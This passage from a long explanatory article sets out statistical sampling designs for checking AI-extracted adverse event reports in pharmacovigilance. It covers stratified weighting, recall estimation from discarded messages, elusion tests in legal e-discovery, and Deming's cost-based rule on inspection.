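The company doesn't know these rates but suspects that scans are the most likely to be wrong. It checks 150 scans, 100 emails and 50 web forms. The inclusion probability is then 150/500, or 0.3, for a scan, 0.04 for an email and about 0.007 for a web form.

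Each report that staff check stands for others they didn't check. To estimate the number of wrong reports in the month, they count every error they find as 1 divided by the report's inclusion probability. An error in a scan counts as 3.3 wrong reports, an error in an email as 25 and an error in a web form as 140. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

In one possible month, staff find errors in six scans, two emails and no web forms. The unweighted error rate is 8/300, or 2.7%. The weighted total is 6 × 3.33 + 2 × 25 + 0 × 140, or 70 wrong reports, which gives an error rate of 0.70%.

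Over many months, the unweighted rate would average 2.6%, nearly three times the true rate of 0.95%. A manager who applied it to all 10,000 reports would expect about 262 wrong ones instead of 95. The unweighted rate also changes whenever the company divides its checks differently among the strata. If it switched to 100 checks in each stratum, the unweighted rate would fall to about 2.0%, and the software would appear to have improved even though only the sample had changed.

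Test sets with extra examples of a rare event can similarly make software look more accurate than it will be in use. Suppose software flags 90% of the reports that mention a pregnancy and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If half the reports in the test set mention a pregnancy, about 95% of the flags are correct. If only 2% of incoming reports mention one, about 27% are correct, even though the software's error rates are the same. A company that knows only the test result will therefore badly underestimate how many flags are false alarms.

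### Ways to divide the checks

Proportional allocation gives each stratum a share of the checks equal to its share of the reports. For the invented company, this means 15 scans, 75 emails and 210 web forms. A simple random sample of 300 has the same numbers on average, but in a particular month it might include as few as eight scans or as many as 22. Proportional allocation removes this variation, and the unweighted rate is correct on average.

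Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, divides a fixed number of checks so that the estimated overall error rate is as precise as possible. It assumes that every check costs the same. The number of checks for stratum h is

n_h = n × N_h × S_h ÷ (sum of N × S over all strata)

where n is the total number of checks, N_h is the number of reports in the stratum and S_h is √(p_h(1 − p_h)), with p_h the stratum's error rate. S_h measures how much the results vary from one report to the next. It is close to zero if nearly all the reports are right, because a few checks then give much the same answer as many.

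For the three strata, N × S is about 98, 314 and 494, so the 300 checks divide into about 32 scans, 104 emails and 164 web forms. Web forms get the most checks despite having the lowest error rate, because they make up 70% of the reports. Scans are eight times as likely to be wrong as web forms but only about 2.8 times as likely to be sampled, because the formula depends roughly on the square root of the error rate.

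Allocation by expected harm also accounts for how much harm the errors could do. Suppose an average error counts as one point of harm in a scan, five in an email and two in a web form, because emails often come from hospital doctors and describe serious reactions. The expected harm per report is then 0.04 points for a scan, 0.08 for an email and 0.01 for a web form. A check is therefore most useful on an email, even though scans contain errors more often.

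If the company wanted only to find as much harm as possible, it would use all 300 checks on emails. It would expect to find errors totalling 24 points, compared with about nine in a simple random sample. A less extreme rule is to divide the checks in proportion to the total expected harm in each stratum. The company would then check 21 scans, 207 emails and 72 web forms, and expect to find errors totalling about 18 points.

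### What 300 checks achieve under each design

The standard error shows how far an estimate typically falls from the true rate because of chance in drawing the sample. For a weighted estimate from several strata it is

standard error = √(sum of W² × p(1 − p) ÷ n over all strata)

where W is the stratum's share of all reports, p its error rate and n the number of checks in it. The table applies this formula to the invented company, ignoring the small correction for finite groups. The mixed design is simply a compromise chosen for comparison.

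| Design | Scans, emails, web forms checked | Errors staff expect to find | Standard error of the overall rate | Average unweighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 15, 75, 210 on average | 2.9 | 0.56 points | 0.95% |
| Proportional | 15, 75, 210 | 2.9 | 0.56 points | 0.95% |
| Neyman | 32, 104, 164 | 3.8 | 0.52 points | 1.3% |
| Mixed | 100, 80, 120 | 5.9 | 0.58 points | 2.0% |
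| Expected harm | 21, 207, 72 | 4.5 | 0.66 points | 1.5% |
| Risk-based | 150, 100, 50 | 7.9 | 0.77 points | 2.6% |

The risk-based design finds almost three times as many errors as the simple random sample, but its estimate of the overall error rate is only as precise as one from a simple random sample of about 159 reports. Most of this imprecision comes from the 50 checks on web forms. In about 78% of months they reveal no errors, and the weighted estimate then averages 0.6%. Each error they do reveal adds 1.4 percentage points to the estimate. Over many months the estimate averages out to the true rate, but it is well below that rate in most months and far above it in others.

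Finding errors and measuring the error rate therefore require different samples. A company that mainly wants to correct bad records should check mostly scans, or mostly emails if the harm from errors matters more than the number found. If it has to report its error rate to an inspector, it needs to sample many more web forms.

The mixed design, however, finds about twice as many errors as the simple random sample and is nearly as precise. A design like this is probably the best choice if the company has only one budget for both purposes. Moving the last 50 checks from scans to other reports means finding two fewer errors a month, but it greatly improves the estimate.

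Neyman allocation is the most precise, but a simple random sample would need only about 344 checks, rather than 300, to match it. None of these designs measures such a low error rate well with 300 checks. For example, if a simple random sample contained three errors, a 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

Neyman allocation also requires error rates that the company doesn't yet have. The company could estimate them from earlier samples, but small samples can lead to absurd allocations. Suppose staff check 50 web forms in a pilot and find no errors, as they would 78% of the time. The estimated error rate is zero, so S is zero and the formula assigns no checks to web forms, which make up 70% of the reports. A cautious guess, such as 0.5% or 1%, is safer.

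The comparison depends entirely on invented rates. A search of PubMed, a database of medical research, found no published comparison of risk-based and uniform checking of case reports, but one search could have missed such a study. Companies that still review every output could compare the two methods with little extra work, because they already know which records contained errors. A computer could draw thousands of risk-based and uniform samples from past months and count how many errors each design would have found.

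### Selection by confidence scores or disagreement

Instead of selecting reports by document type, a company could check those to which its software assigns the lowest confidence scores. CIOMS says that organisations must make sure these scores are valid and explain to users what they mean.

The simplest confidence scores may be of little use. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) considers three common ones for data that LLMs extract from documents: the probability the model assigned to each piece of text it produced, the confidence it states when asked, and the agreement between its answers when the same request is run several times. At practical thresholds, all three tended to accept nearly everything, so they didn't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones.

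*Beyond Logprobs* proposes comparing two readings of the same document. In one, the model looks for each field's value separately. In the other, it lists the values it finds in the whole document, without being asked for any particular field. Among the extractions with the highest confidence, 99.1% were correct, compared with about 73.3% of all extractions.

That is a large improvement, but it doesn't justify leaving the high-confidence group unchecked. With 50 fields per case report, 99.1% accuracy per field and independent errors, about 36% of the reports would still contain at least one error. Many of those errors might be minor, but the confidence score wouldn't show which.

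Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, present a method that scores the trustworthiness of the whole output and of each field. Field scores could save time even when staff review the whole record, because staff can see where to look first. On four datasets, with outputs from models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, the method detected errors better than existing techniques. Goh and Mueller work for Cleanlab, which developed the method, so an independent test would be valuable.

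Neither paper shows how well these scores would work on adverse event reports. *Beyond Logprobs* is aimed at financial, compliance and procurement documents, which may be more regular than a patient's email. A company could test a score by checking random samples of reports with low, medium and high confidence. If the error rate hardly differs between these groups, the score isn't worth using for choosing which reports to check.

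Checking the reports with the lowest confidence scores could find many more errors than random sampling, if the scores predict errors well. Suppose the 1,000 reports with the lowest confidence contain 60 of the month's 95 wrong reports. If staff used all 300 checks on this group, they would expect to find 18 errors, about six times as many as in a simple random sample. If the scores were unrelated to errors, they would expect to find about three, the same as with random sampling. But in both cases they would learn nothing about the other 9,000 reports.

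Staff can also select reports on which two models disagree, and CIOMS suggests running an independent model in parallel as a form of oversight. Comparing models works best for fields with few possible values, because two models will almost never write the same narrative. In an invented example, the company's software puts 95 of the 10,000 reports in the wrong seriousness category. A second model gets 200 wrong, including 38 of the same reports. The models disagree on 219 reports, and staff who check all of these find 57 of the software's 95 errors.

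This is a very good yield from 219 checks, but the checks miss the 38 errors that both models made, just as comparing two versions of the same software misses the errors they share. Confidence scores may miss them too, because both models can assign high confidence to the same misreading.

### A random minimum in every stratum

A report that can't enter the sample has an inclusion probability of zero. Weighting can't correct for this, because a report's weight is one divided by its inclusion probability. If the company used all 300 checks on the 500 scans, staff would expect to find 12 errors, more than under any design in the table. But the sample would look the same whether none or all of the 9,500 other reports were wrong. Even if staff knew that exactly 20 scans were wrong, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 95.2%.

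If web forms had few errors last year, the company can assume that they still do, but its current sample provides no evidence of this. The assumption also becomes harder to test the longer nobody checks a web form.

The remedy is to reserve a minimum number of checks for every stratum and to choose those reports at random. In the example with two models, staff have 81 checks left after reviewing the 219 disagreements. They can use these on a random sample of the 9,781 reports on which the models agree. The 57 errors among the disagreements each count once, because staff checked every report in that group. Each error in the sample of 81 counts as about 121 wrong reports, because the sample represents all 9,781.

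The weighted estimate is then correct on average but imprecise. Its standard error is 0.68 points, larger than that of a simple random sample of 300, and there is about a 73% chance that the 81 checks will include none of the 38 shared errors. The random checks can reveal that the models share a weakness, but they may miss it.

The minimum sample per stratum should depend on the error rate the company wants to rule out. If staff check 50 web forms and find no errors, the upper 95% bound on that stratum's error rate is 5.8%, or about 407 wrong reports. With 120 error-free checks the bound is 2.5%, and getting it below 1% would take 299, almost the whole monthly budget. A fixed minimum of five or ten reports per stratum would satisfy a rule to check every group, but would detect little except very common errors.

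A larger minimum sample also helps when the company's beliefs about risk are out of date. If a change to the web form raised its error rate from 0.5% to 2%, web forms with errors would rise from 35 to 140 a month. A sample of 50 would contain no errors about 36% of the time, compared with about 9% for a sample of 120.

Staff should be free to check a report simply because it looks odd. They should correct any error they find but leave the extra check out of the weighted estimate, because the report's chance of being chosen is unknown. For all other checks, the company should record the stratum and the inclusion probability when it draws the sample. Without both, no one can later work out the error rate from the results.

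## Sampling for what the AI missed

Strata, weights and random minimums apply to a list of finished case reports. A message that the software wrongly sets aside is not on that list, so the staff could check all 10,000 finished reports and never see it. They have to sample from other lists to find what the software left out.

### Where to look for each kind of miss

| Mistake | List to sample from | What staff look for |
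|---|---|---|
| The software discards a message that describes an adverse event | All messages set aside at intake | Any possible reaction to a medicine |
| It merges two patients' reports as duplicates | All merged reports, each with its supposed match | Signs of two patients or two events |
| It labels a serious case non-serious | All cases labelled non-serious | Any seriousness criterion in the source |
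| It leaves a fact out of the record | Source documents of finished cases | Reactions, medicines and dates that no field contains |

Staff can sample from these lists only if the company keeps the records. If a mailbox deletes discarded messages after 30 days, or a merge overwrites one of the two reports, staff have nothing to sample. Some messages may also never reach the software, for example because an attachment failed to open. A sample of the software's decisions won't include those messages, but staff can compare the number of messages that arrived with the number the software processed.

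Wrongly merging two reports removes a patient from the count. Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports*, tested a new version of vigiMatch, which looks for duplicates in VigiBase. They read random selections of the pairs it had flagged. For vaccines, 92% of the pairs were duplicates, but for other medicines only 54% were. An earlier version of vigiMatch, used for comparison, reached 41%.

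VigiBase reports contain little that identifies a patient, so a company with names and birth dates should detect duplicates more accurately. But if the invented company merged 200 reports a month with a precision of 54%, it would lose 92 separate cases a month. CIOMS notes that an organisation may flag possible duplicates more broadly when a person reviews every suggested pair than when software removes reports automatically. Automatic merges therefore need closer checking, and with only 200 a month, staff could read them all.

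Finished cases are the right list to sample from when checking for facts missing from a record. A checker who starts with the record tends to confirm what is there, so it is safer to read the source first, note every reaction and medicine in it, and then open the record. Software could save time by highlighting the source passages behind each entry, so that staff read only the rest. That works only if the links between entries and passages are reliable, and the large model in Wu and colleagues' test invented some of its text positions.

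### Estimating missed cases from discarded messages

Suppose that 2,000 of the invented company's monthly reports come through a customer service mailbox. The software finds these 2,000 true cases and discards 20,000 other messages, of which 40 contain an adverse event. Its recall is therefore:

recall = found ÷ (found + missed) = 2,000 ÷ 2,040 = 98%

The company doesn't know about the 40 missed cases, so staff read a random sample of 300 discards. There is a 55% chance that the sample contains none of the 40. If it contains none, the error rate could still be as high as about 1% by the rule of three, or 200 missed cases among the 20,000 discards. The company can then only conclude that recall is at least about 91% (2,000 ÷ 2,200), although the true figure is 98%.

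About a third of the time, the sample contains exactly one missed case. The best estimate is then 67 missed cases and a recall of 97%, but the upper 95% bound is about 314 missed cases, so recall could be as low as 86%. Increasing the sample size narrows the gap between the estimate and the bound only slowly.

| Discards checked | Missed cases that a clean sample still allows | Recall it supports | Chance of a clean sample if 40 cases are missing |
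|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 200 | 91% | 55% |
| 600 | About 100 | 95% | 30% |
| 1,500 | About 40 | 98% | 4% |
| 3,000 | About 20 | 99% | Under 1% |

If software has a recall of 98%, a sample of its discards will rarely support a claim of 98%. That claim requires a sample of 1,500 with no missed cases, but when the discards contain 40 missed cases, a sample of that size will usually include about three, which supports a recall of about 95%. To claim 98%, a company needs software with considerably higher recall or must read most of the discards.

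Discards are at least quick to read. If a full comparison of a record with its source takes 20 minutes, the company's 300 monthly checks take 100 hours. Deciding whether a short message mentions a reaction might take one minute. At that speed, staff could read about 1,440 discards in 24 hours of work, which would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 40. These times are invented, but the company should measure its own before ruling out the larger sample.

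### When the AI's labels decide what gets checked

Cases the software labels non-serious still produce finished reports, so staff can sample them as usual. Risk-based sampling is dangerous when it uses those labels to judge risk.

In a hypothetical month, the software labels 60 cases as fatal, 3,940 as serious for other reasons and 6,000 as non-serious. The company checks all 60 fatal cases, 180 of the other serious ones and 60 of the non-serious ones. If ten of the cases labelled non-serious were actually deaths, each would have only a 1% chance of being checked, while a correctly labelled death is certain to be checked.

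The 60 checks have less than a 10% chance of including any of the ten, whereas a simple random sample of 300 would have a 26% chance. The design meant to protect fatal cases is much worse than random sampling at finding the deaths that the software missed. Its results will still look excellent, because staff will confirm each month that every case labelled fatal has been handled with care.

The wrong labels make a weighted estimate erratic but don't bias it, since the company still knows each report's inclusion probability. The month has ten missed deaths, but the estimate is 100 if the 60 checks find one and zero if they find none.

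It is better to form the strata from information the software didn't produce. Staff could search the source documents of all 6,000 non-serious cases for words such as "died", "funeral" or "intensive care", and read every match. The search would find the case of the daughter who asked for a refund and mentioned in the last sentence that her father had died. It would miss a case where a son wrote "we lost Dad in March", so staff would still need to take a random sample of the remaining cases.

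Once staff know that the software misses signs of seriousness, they could temporarily review all non-serious cases, as CIOMS suggests. This would remove the sampling problem, because the review would include every case mislabelled as non-serious. But full comparisons of 6,000 cases, at 20 minutes each, would take 2,000 hours a month. Reading only for signs of seriousness might take two minutes per case, or 200 hours a month, which is still twice the time the company spends on all its checks.

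Staff may have to recheck even more cases if the fault is old. Each month, the sample of 60 has a less than 10% chance of including one of the missed deaths, so it would take more than ten months on average to include one. By then, over 60,000 non-serious cases could need another look. The best way to reduce that number is to find the cause. For instance, if the software ignores the end of long emails, staff can recheck the old cases that arrived as long emails and skip those from web forms.

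### Enriched samples

Only one in 500 of the mailbox's discards contains an adverse event, so staff who read them at random spend nearly all their time on delivery complaints. An enriched sample has a larger share of messages with adverse events than a random sample. The company could build one by searching the discards for words such as "rash" or "dizzy", or by running a second model on them. It could also lower the decision threshold, the score a message needs before the software treats it as a possible case. If the threshold is 0.5, staff could read the discards that scored between 0.2 and 0.5.

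Suppose that 1,000 of the 20,000 discards contain one of the chosen words, and that 15 of the 40 missed cases are among them. A random 300 of these 1,000 messages would include four or five missed cases on average, compared with fewer than one in a random 300 of all the discards. The sample chosen by words is therefore better for finding and correcting misses.

It is a poor basis for estimating recall. If staff read all 1,000 messages, found all 15 cases and assumed the AI had missed no others, they would calculate a recall of 99.3%. The other 25 missed cases are in messages without any of the words. CIOMS warns that a method used to collect extra examples for a test set may leave out those that are hardest for the AI, which makes recall look too high.

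Suppose that 1,800 of the invented mailbox's 2,040 true cases contain a word on the list and 240 don't, and that the software misses 15 of the 1,800 and 25 of the 240. Its recall is then 99.2% for the cases with a word on the list and 89.6% for the others. A test set collected with the word list would contain only the easier group.

A second model has a similar weakness if it tends to miss the same cases. Suppose it finds 1,900 of the 2,040 cases, including ten that the first model missed. The first model found the other 1,890, which suggests that its recall is 1,890 ÷ 1,900, or 99.5%. This estimate assumes that the models make mistakes independently, but in that case the second model would have found about 37 of the 40 cases that the first missed. Lowering the threshold has a different weakness, because the sample still excludes messages that the first model discarded with high confidence.

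Enriched samples also make precision look too high, as the earlier example of a test set with extra pregnancy reports showed. Staff can get an unbiased estimate fairly easily by taking a random sample of what the software flagged in normal use and counting how many flags were right. According to CIOMS, such a sample is specific to the model, so staff must draw it again or extend it after the model changes. It can't be used to estimate recall, because it contains nothing the software failed to flag. Celgene's sample of true positives had the same limitation.

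The company can combine both approaches by reading 150 of the discards that contain a listed word and 150 of the other 19,000. It would expect to find about four times as many missed cases as with a simple random sample, and weighting would keep the estimate correct on average. However, the combined sample gives a weaker guarantee about how many missed cases remain. Even if none of the 150 discards without a listed word is a missed case, up to about 375 missed cases could remain among the 19,000.

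### Pregnancies, duplicates and names

Norén and colleagues warn that AI for detecting rare events looks better than it is when test sets have an unrealistic share of those events or lack difficult examples. They draw on pharmacovigilance studies of three tools: a set of rules that retrieves reports about pregnancy, a method for finding duplicates, and an LLM that removes people's names from text.

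The international format for case reports has no field that marks a report as pregnancy-related, so the rules have to combine several other fields. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Pregnancy algorithm* describes rules that first exclude reports unlikely to concern a pregnancy, then flag the remaining ones that meet at least one criterion. The centre, which runs VigiBase, evaluated the rules on about 8,000 hand-annotated reports. Recall was 75% overall and 91% for reports in the current electronic format, E2B.

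Anyone who read only the flagged reports would not have known that a quarter of the pregnancies were missing. Finding this out required reading 8,000 reports, more than two years of checks for the invented company. Some omissions are deliberate, because the rules exclude patients over 50 and exposure through the father or breast milk. An analyst who wants those cases has to search for them separately.

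Duplicates are so rare among all possible pairs of reports that even a sample of that size would be useless. CIOMS calculates that if 10% of the reports in a database of a million have one duplicate, a random pair has a one in ten million chance of being a match. Barrett and colleagues call random sampling for this purpose "intractable". For training, they drew 100 million random pairs as examples of non-duplicates and expected at most a few real duplicates among them.

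They measured recall on duplicates that others had already identified, and the results depended heavily on the source of those duplicates. Across the test sets, recall ranged from 40% to 86% for medicines and from 80% to 85% for vaccines. The earlier version's recall ranged from 24% to 53%. A company that saw only the best result for medicines would reach the opposite conclusion about the software from one that saw only the worst.

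None of these figures is a definitive recall, because each depends on how people collected the pairs. One American set contained duplicates that the FDA's detection system had found and a reviewer had confirmed, so it left out any that the system had missed. For a smaller set, FDA safety reviewers identified the duplicates within 12 case series, and two people annotated each report. Some of the European pairs came from a field that links a report to an earlier transmission, and vigiMatch also uses that field to detect duplicates. Barrett and colleagues allowed for this in their evaluation, but a test that didn't would have credited the software with finding pairs that were already labelled.

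vigiMatch also never compares two reports unless they share at least one medicine and one broad class of reaction. This keeps the number of comparisons manageable. But if one copy of a report names the wrong medicine, the pair may never be compared, and a sample of the pairs that the method considered and rejected won't contain it.

Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of how well software removes people's names. If one word in 1,000 is part of a person's name, software that removes nothing is 99.9% accurate.

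Norén and colleagues propose complementing such statistics with structured case-level examination, in which people study individual results. They also offer a checklist for organisations that buy or develop such software. CIOMS, whose working group included Norén, recommends reading correct results as well as errors, to see whether the software solves hard cases or only trivial ones.

For the mailbox, this reading may be more useful than the recall estimate, because a sample of 300 discards will usually contain no missed case or just one. If the one miss is an email that opens with "your tablets put me in hospital", the software has failed at something basic and has probably missed other cases. If it is a joking remark about a sleepless night in a long message about delivery times, two experts might disagree about whether it describes a reaction. Staff should also read some of the 2,000 cases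 the software found. If nearly all of them contain the words "side effect", the software may be doing little more than a keyword search.

### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers have argued about sampling discarded documents for well over a decade. In a lawsuit, one side may have to search millions of emails and hand over the "responsive" ones, which the other side is entitled to see. Software ranks the documents, reviewers read the highest-ranked ones, and the rest form the discard pile, or null set. In an elusion test, staff read a random sample of the null set. The share of responsive documents in the sample is the elusion rate, and multiplying it by the size of the null set estimates how many the search missed. The formula used for the mailbox then gives recall.

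The method is popular partly because estimating recall from a random sample of the whole collection can require a very large sample. When responsive documents are rare, reviewers would need to sample about 9,500 to 38,000 documents, according to an article on JD Supra, a legal publishing site. e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012) records an early dispute over a search in which only about 0.13% of the documents were responsive. One side had estimated the total number of responsive documents from an initial random sample and compared it with the number found. At that prevalence, a sample of 1,500 contains two responsive documents on average. More than a quarter of the time, it would contain either none or at least four, so the estimated total would be zero or at least double the true number.

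Elusion tests need fewer documents, but a low elusion rate can hide poor recall when there are few true cases to find. Suppose the company has a second mailbox in which the software finds 100 true cases and discards 20,000 messages, 40 of them wrongly. The elusion rate is 0.2%, the same as in the first mailbox, but recall is 71% instead of 98%. Finding no missed cases in a sample of 300 discarded messages would support a recall of only 33%.

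The elusion rate alone does not show how complete a search was. In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a patent dispute over a fan worn around the neck, the parties disagreed about whether the plaintiff had handed over all its relevant emails. According to the law firm Sidley, a court-appointed special master worked with them on an order that required the plaintiff to redo part of its production and run an elusion test. The plaintiff sampled 2,397 documents and found two more responsive ones, according to the ruling published by FindLaw. That is a rate of 0.08%, with an upper 95% bound of about 0.26%. In a hypothetical null set of 500,000 documents, the bound would allow about 1,300 misses. Recall would then be at least 97% if the search had found 50,000 responsive documents, but could be as low as 28% if it had found 500.

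*There is no one size fits all sample size*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, works through a case with few responsive documents. Reviewers find three in a sample of 1,078 from the discard pile, so the pile probably holds between 60 and 810, and recall is probably between 83% and 99%. The article treats this range as adequate. That may be right for a lawsuit, where the standard is a reasonable search rather than a perfect one. At 83% recall, about one adverse event in six at a drug company would never become a case report.

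The elusion test can also overstate recall, however large the sample, because it checks only the unread documents. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives a hypothetical collection of five million documents. Reviewers marked 250,000 as responsive and 750,000 as non-responsive, and nobody read the other four million. An elusion sample suggests that 80,000 of the unread documents are responsive, so recall appears to be 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. Samples from the other two groups then show that only 225,000 of the documents marked responsive were responsive, and that reviewers had wrongly rejected 300,000 more. Recall is actually 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%.

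Those figures are invented, but the article also cites measured differences. In a 2024 comparison by O'Halloran, Grossman and colleagues, elusion tests overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in some instances. In a study published by the law firm Redgrave in June 2026, recall was 100% based on an elusion sample but 64% based on an expert's blind review of a random sample from the whole collection. The article's author works for an e-discovery company and has advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests. Still, courts in litigation over Uber and insulin prices have rejected plans based on an elusion sample alone and required samples from all three groups.

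Suppose the software at the invented company also passes another 500 messages from the first mailbox to staff as possible cases, and staff dismiss them. Neither sample can include these messages, because they are not among the finished reports or the software's discards. If 5% of them describe an adverse event, staff have missed 25 cases in addition to the 40 the software missed, and the recall of the whole intake process is 96.9%. Reading a random 100 of the 500 would take less than two hours and would almost certainly turn up at least one of the 25.

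## Sampling over time: stable processes, new model versions and reduced checking

All the samples discussed so far describe lists that already exist, such as a month's finished reports or discarded messages. A company also wants to know whether next month's reports will be as good, and whether a good record justifies fewer checks. The answers depend on how much the software and the incoming reports stay the same.

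### Is a month of AI output a lot?

The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* cites a definition under which a manufacturing lot is a quantity "accumulated under conditions that are considered uniform for sampling purposes". Reports processed in the same calendar month may not meet this definition, because during that month a vendor may replace the model, someone may reword the prompt (the written instructions the model follows), or a new edition of MedDRA may come into use. CIOMS also distinguishes static models from dynamic ones, which keep learning from incoming data. With a dynamic model, reports processed on the 1st and the 30th go through slightly different software.

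Suppose an update on the 20th raises the invented company's error rate from 0.5% to 3.5%. The average for the month is 1.5%, or 150 wrong reports in 10,000. A simple random sample of 300 estimates that average without bias, even though nearly four-fifths of the errors fall in the last ten days. But the average badly understates next month's errors, which will number about 350 if nobody fixes the fault.

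*On Probability As a Basis For Action* (Deming, 1975) distinguishes enumerative studies from analytic ones. An enumerative study estimates how many units in a frame belong to some class, such as how many of the month's records are wrong. An analytic study provides a basis for acting on the process that will produce future units. Random selection is enough for an enumerative study, but an analytic study also needs a reason to think that the model, the prompt, the dictionary and the mix of reports will stay the same. Increasing the sample size cannot provide that reason.

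SAS's *Types of Sampling Plans* makes a similar distinction for acceptance sampling. A Type A sample represents one finite lot, and a Type B sample represents a series of lots or the process that produces them. The company can make its lots more uniform by starting a new one whenever it knows something has changed. In the example, it would treat the first 20 days and the last ten as separate lots. About 200 of the 300 checks would fall in the first lot, with one error on average, and about 100 in the second, with three or four. That difference is too small to prove much, but staff could use it to decide which records to read next.

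### The cost of checking whole clusters

As noted earlier, clustered errors are not a problem for a simple random sample, but they become one when staff sample by cluster. It is quicker to check ten reports from one hospital's file than to open ten files, so a team might check ten reports from each of 30 sources and still record 300 checks.

The intra-cluster correlation, written ρ, measures how much alike reports from the same source are. It is 0 if knowing that one report is wrong reveals nothing about the next report from that source, and 1 if each source's reports are all right or all wrong. With an overall error rate of 1% and a ρ of 0.2, a report has about a 21% chance of being wrong if another one from the same source is wrong. The number of independent reports that a clustered sample is worth is

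effective sample size = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where m is the number of reports checked per source. For 300 reports in groups of ten, this is 300 ÷ 2.8, or about 107. By the rule of three, 300 clean reports would put the upper bound on the error rate at about 2.8% instead of 1%.

Suppose the month has 100 wrong reports and, in the extreme case, these are all the reports from ten of 1,000 equally large sources. A team that checks 30 whole sources has only a 26% chance of finding any of the errors, compared with 95% for 300 random checks. Checking whole sources may still be worthwhile if it saves enough time, but the company has to estimate ρ from its own results and report the effective sample size, because applying the ordinary formulas to 300 would greatly overstate its certainty.

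### Mood's result about the unchecked reports

In 1943 the statistician Alexander Mood proved that when a process is perfectly stable, the number of errors in a sample is unrelated to the number in the rest of the batch. Checking a sample to judge the rest seems to assume that the two are related. Suppose that each report has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and staff check 300 reports from a batch of 10,000. The other 9,700 contain 97 errors on average, whether staff find no errors or nine, just as nine heads in a row don't change the chance of heads on a fair coin's next toss.

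This undermines much of the acceptance plan described earlier. If the software's error rate is a constant 7%, the plan with 200 checks and an acceptance number of 14 fails 43% of months, and staff must review 9,800 more reports for each failed month. Those reports are no worse than the ones in the months that passed, so the company would correct as many reports on average by reviewing 43% of months chosen at random.

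A sample is part of its lot, so the number of errors in the whole lot depends partly on the number in the sample. With a known error rate p and r errors in the sample, the expected total is (N − n) × p + r, which here is 97 if the sample has no errors and 106 if it has nine. Two writers in an Australian quality magazine concluded in 1991 that a sample contains no information about its lot, but Barnett (1991), in *The Validity of Sampling Theory*, replied that they had misread Mood.

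Barnett is right, but the gain is small. By his formula, the sample reduces uncertainty about the lot, measured as variance, by only n/N, which is 3% for the invented company. This gain disappears once staff correct the errors they find, because all the remaining errors are then in the unchecked part.

A better defence of sampling is that no company knows its error rate in advance, and that rate may change. Suppose the software normally gets 0.5% of reports wrong, but in one month out of ten a fault raises this to 5%. If 300 checks find one error, the month is almost certainly normal and the unchecked reports contain about 49 errors. If they find eight, there is a 94% chance that the month is faulty, and the unchecked reports contain about 460 errors on average. The sample is useful here because it helps show which kind of month it was. *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by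 Attributes* (Hald, 1978) gives a related reason for the restrictions in the classical plans, which is to protect against the effects of outliers.

So a failed batch should lead staff to look for a change in the software or the reports. If they find none, and earlier months had the same error rate, a full review of only that month's reports is hard to justify. Improving the software or fully reviewing every month's reports would make more sense.

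### Deming's rule of all or none

Deming used Mood's theorem to argue against sampling plans and proposed a rule based on cost. Let k₁ be the cost of checking one item, k₂ the cost of letting one faulty item through and p the error rate. If a company checks a share f of its items and corrects every error it finds, the average cost per item is

f × k₁ + (1 − f) × p × k₂

This is linear in f, so the company's cheapest choice is to check everything if p is greater than k₁/k₂ and nothing if p is smaller.

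SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) repeats two examples from Deming's book *Out of the Crisis*. A television maker spent $0.30 to test each integrated circuit, and a faulty one cost $30 to find and replace in a finished set, so the break-even error rate was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were faulty, yet the company tested them all, wasting nearly $18 on every set of 60 circuits. In a department store, a check cost $0.25 and a mistake cost $500 to correct later. The break-even rate was 0.05% and the actual rate was 0.1%, so checking every transaction was cheaper.

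Suppose a check costs the invented company $15 and an uncorrected major or critical error costs it $1,000 on average, so the break-even rate is 1.5%. The next table applies the rule to the three strata used earlier.

| Stratum | Reports | Error rate | Cost of checking all | Cost of errors if none are checked | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans and handwritten forms | 500 | 4% | $7,500 | $20,000 | Check all |
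| Emails and letters | 2,500 | 1.6% | $37,500 | $40,000 | Check all |
| Web forms | 7,000 | 0.5% | $105,000 | $35,000 | Check none |

If the company follows the rule, its monthly cost is $80,000, compared with $95,000 for no checks and $150,000 for checking everything. But following the rule requires 3,000 checks a month, ten times what the company's staff can do. A simple random sample of 300 costs $4,500 and removes about three errors, worth $2,850 in total, so it loses money as a way of catching errors. It can be justified only by the information it provides.

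The result for emails is sensitive to the assumed cost of an error. If an error costs $900 instead of $1,000, the break-even rate rises to 1.67% and emails move from full checking to none. In *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden*, a master's thesis about a maker of car air-conditioning compressors, Puntel (1995) found such costs very hard to determine. The data come from several departments, and the same analyst can reach a completely different answer by counting slightly different items. Puntel expected analysts without accurate figures to overestimate the cost of an error, which makes full inspection the usual practice. The temptation to overestimate would be even greater when the error is a missed death.

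Puntel also pointed out that somebody has to inspect items to estimate p before using the rule to decide whether to inspect. There is no reason to expect p to stay constant, so somebody has to estimate it again from time to time. Deming's followers partly agree. SPC for Excel cautions that "no inspection" still means enough checks to know that the supplier's process is under control. Papadakis, an inspection specialist, noted that the rule assumes continuous monitoring and no batches from a period when the process was out of control. In several of his manufacturing examples, the process never became good enough to stop full inspection.

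Deming's rule also assumes that a faulty part makes the finished product fail its final test, so the television maker would soon notice if its circuits got worse. Case reports have no final test, so if the software records the wrong start date, an assessor may dismiss the case and nobody will ever trace the mistake. A company that stopped checking its web forms would save money at an error rate of 0.5%, but it would have little chance of noticing a rise to 5%.

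### Control charts and cumulative sums

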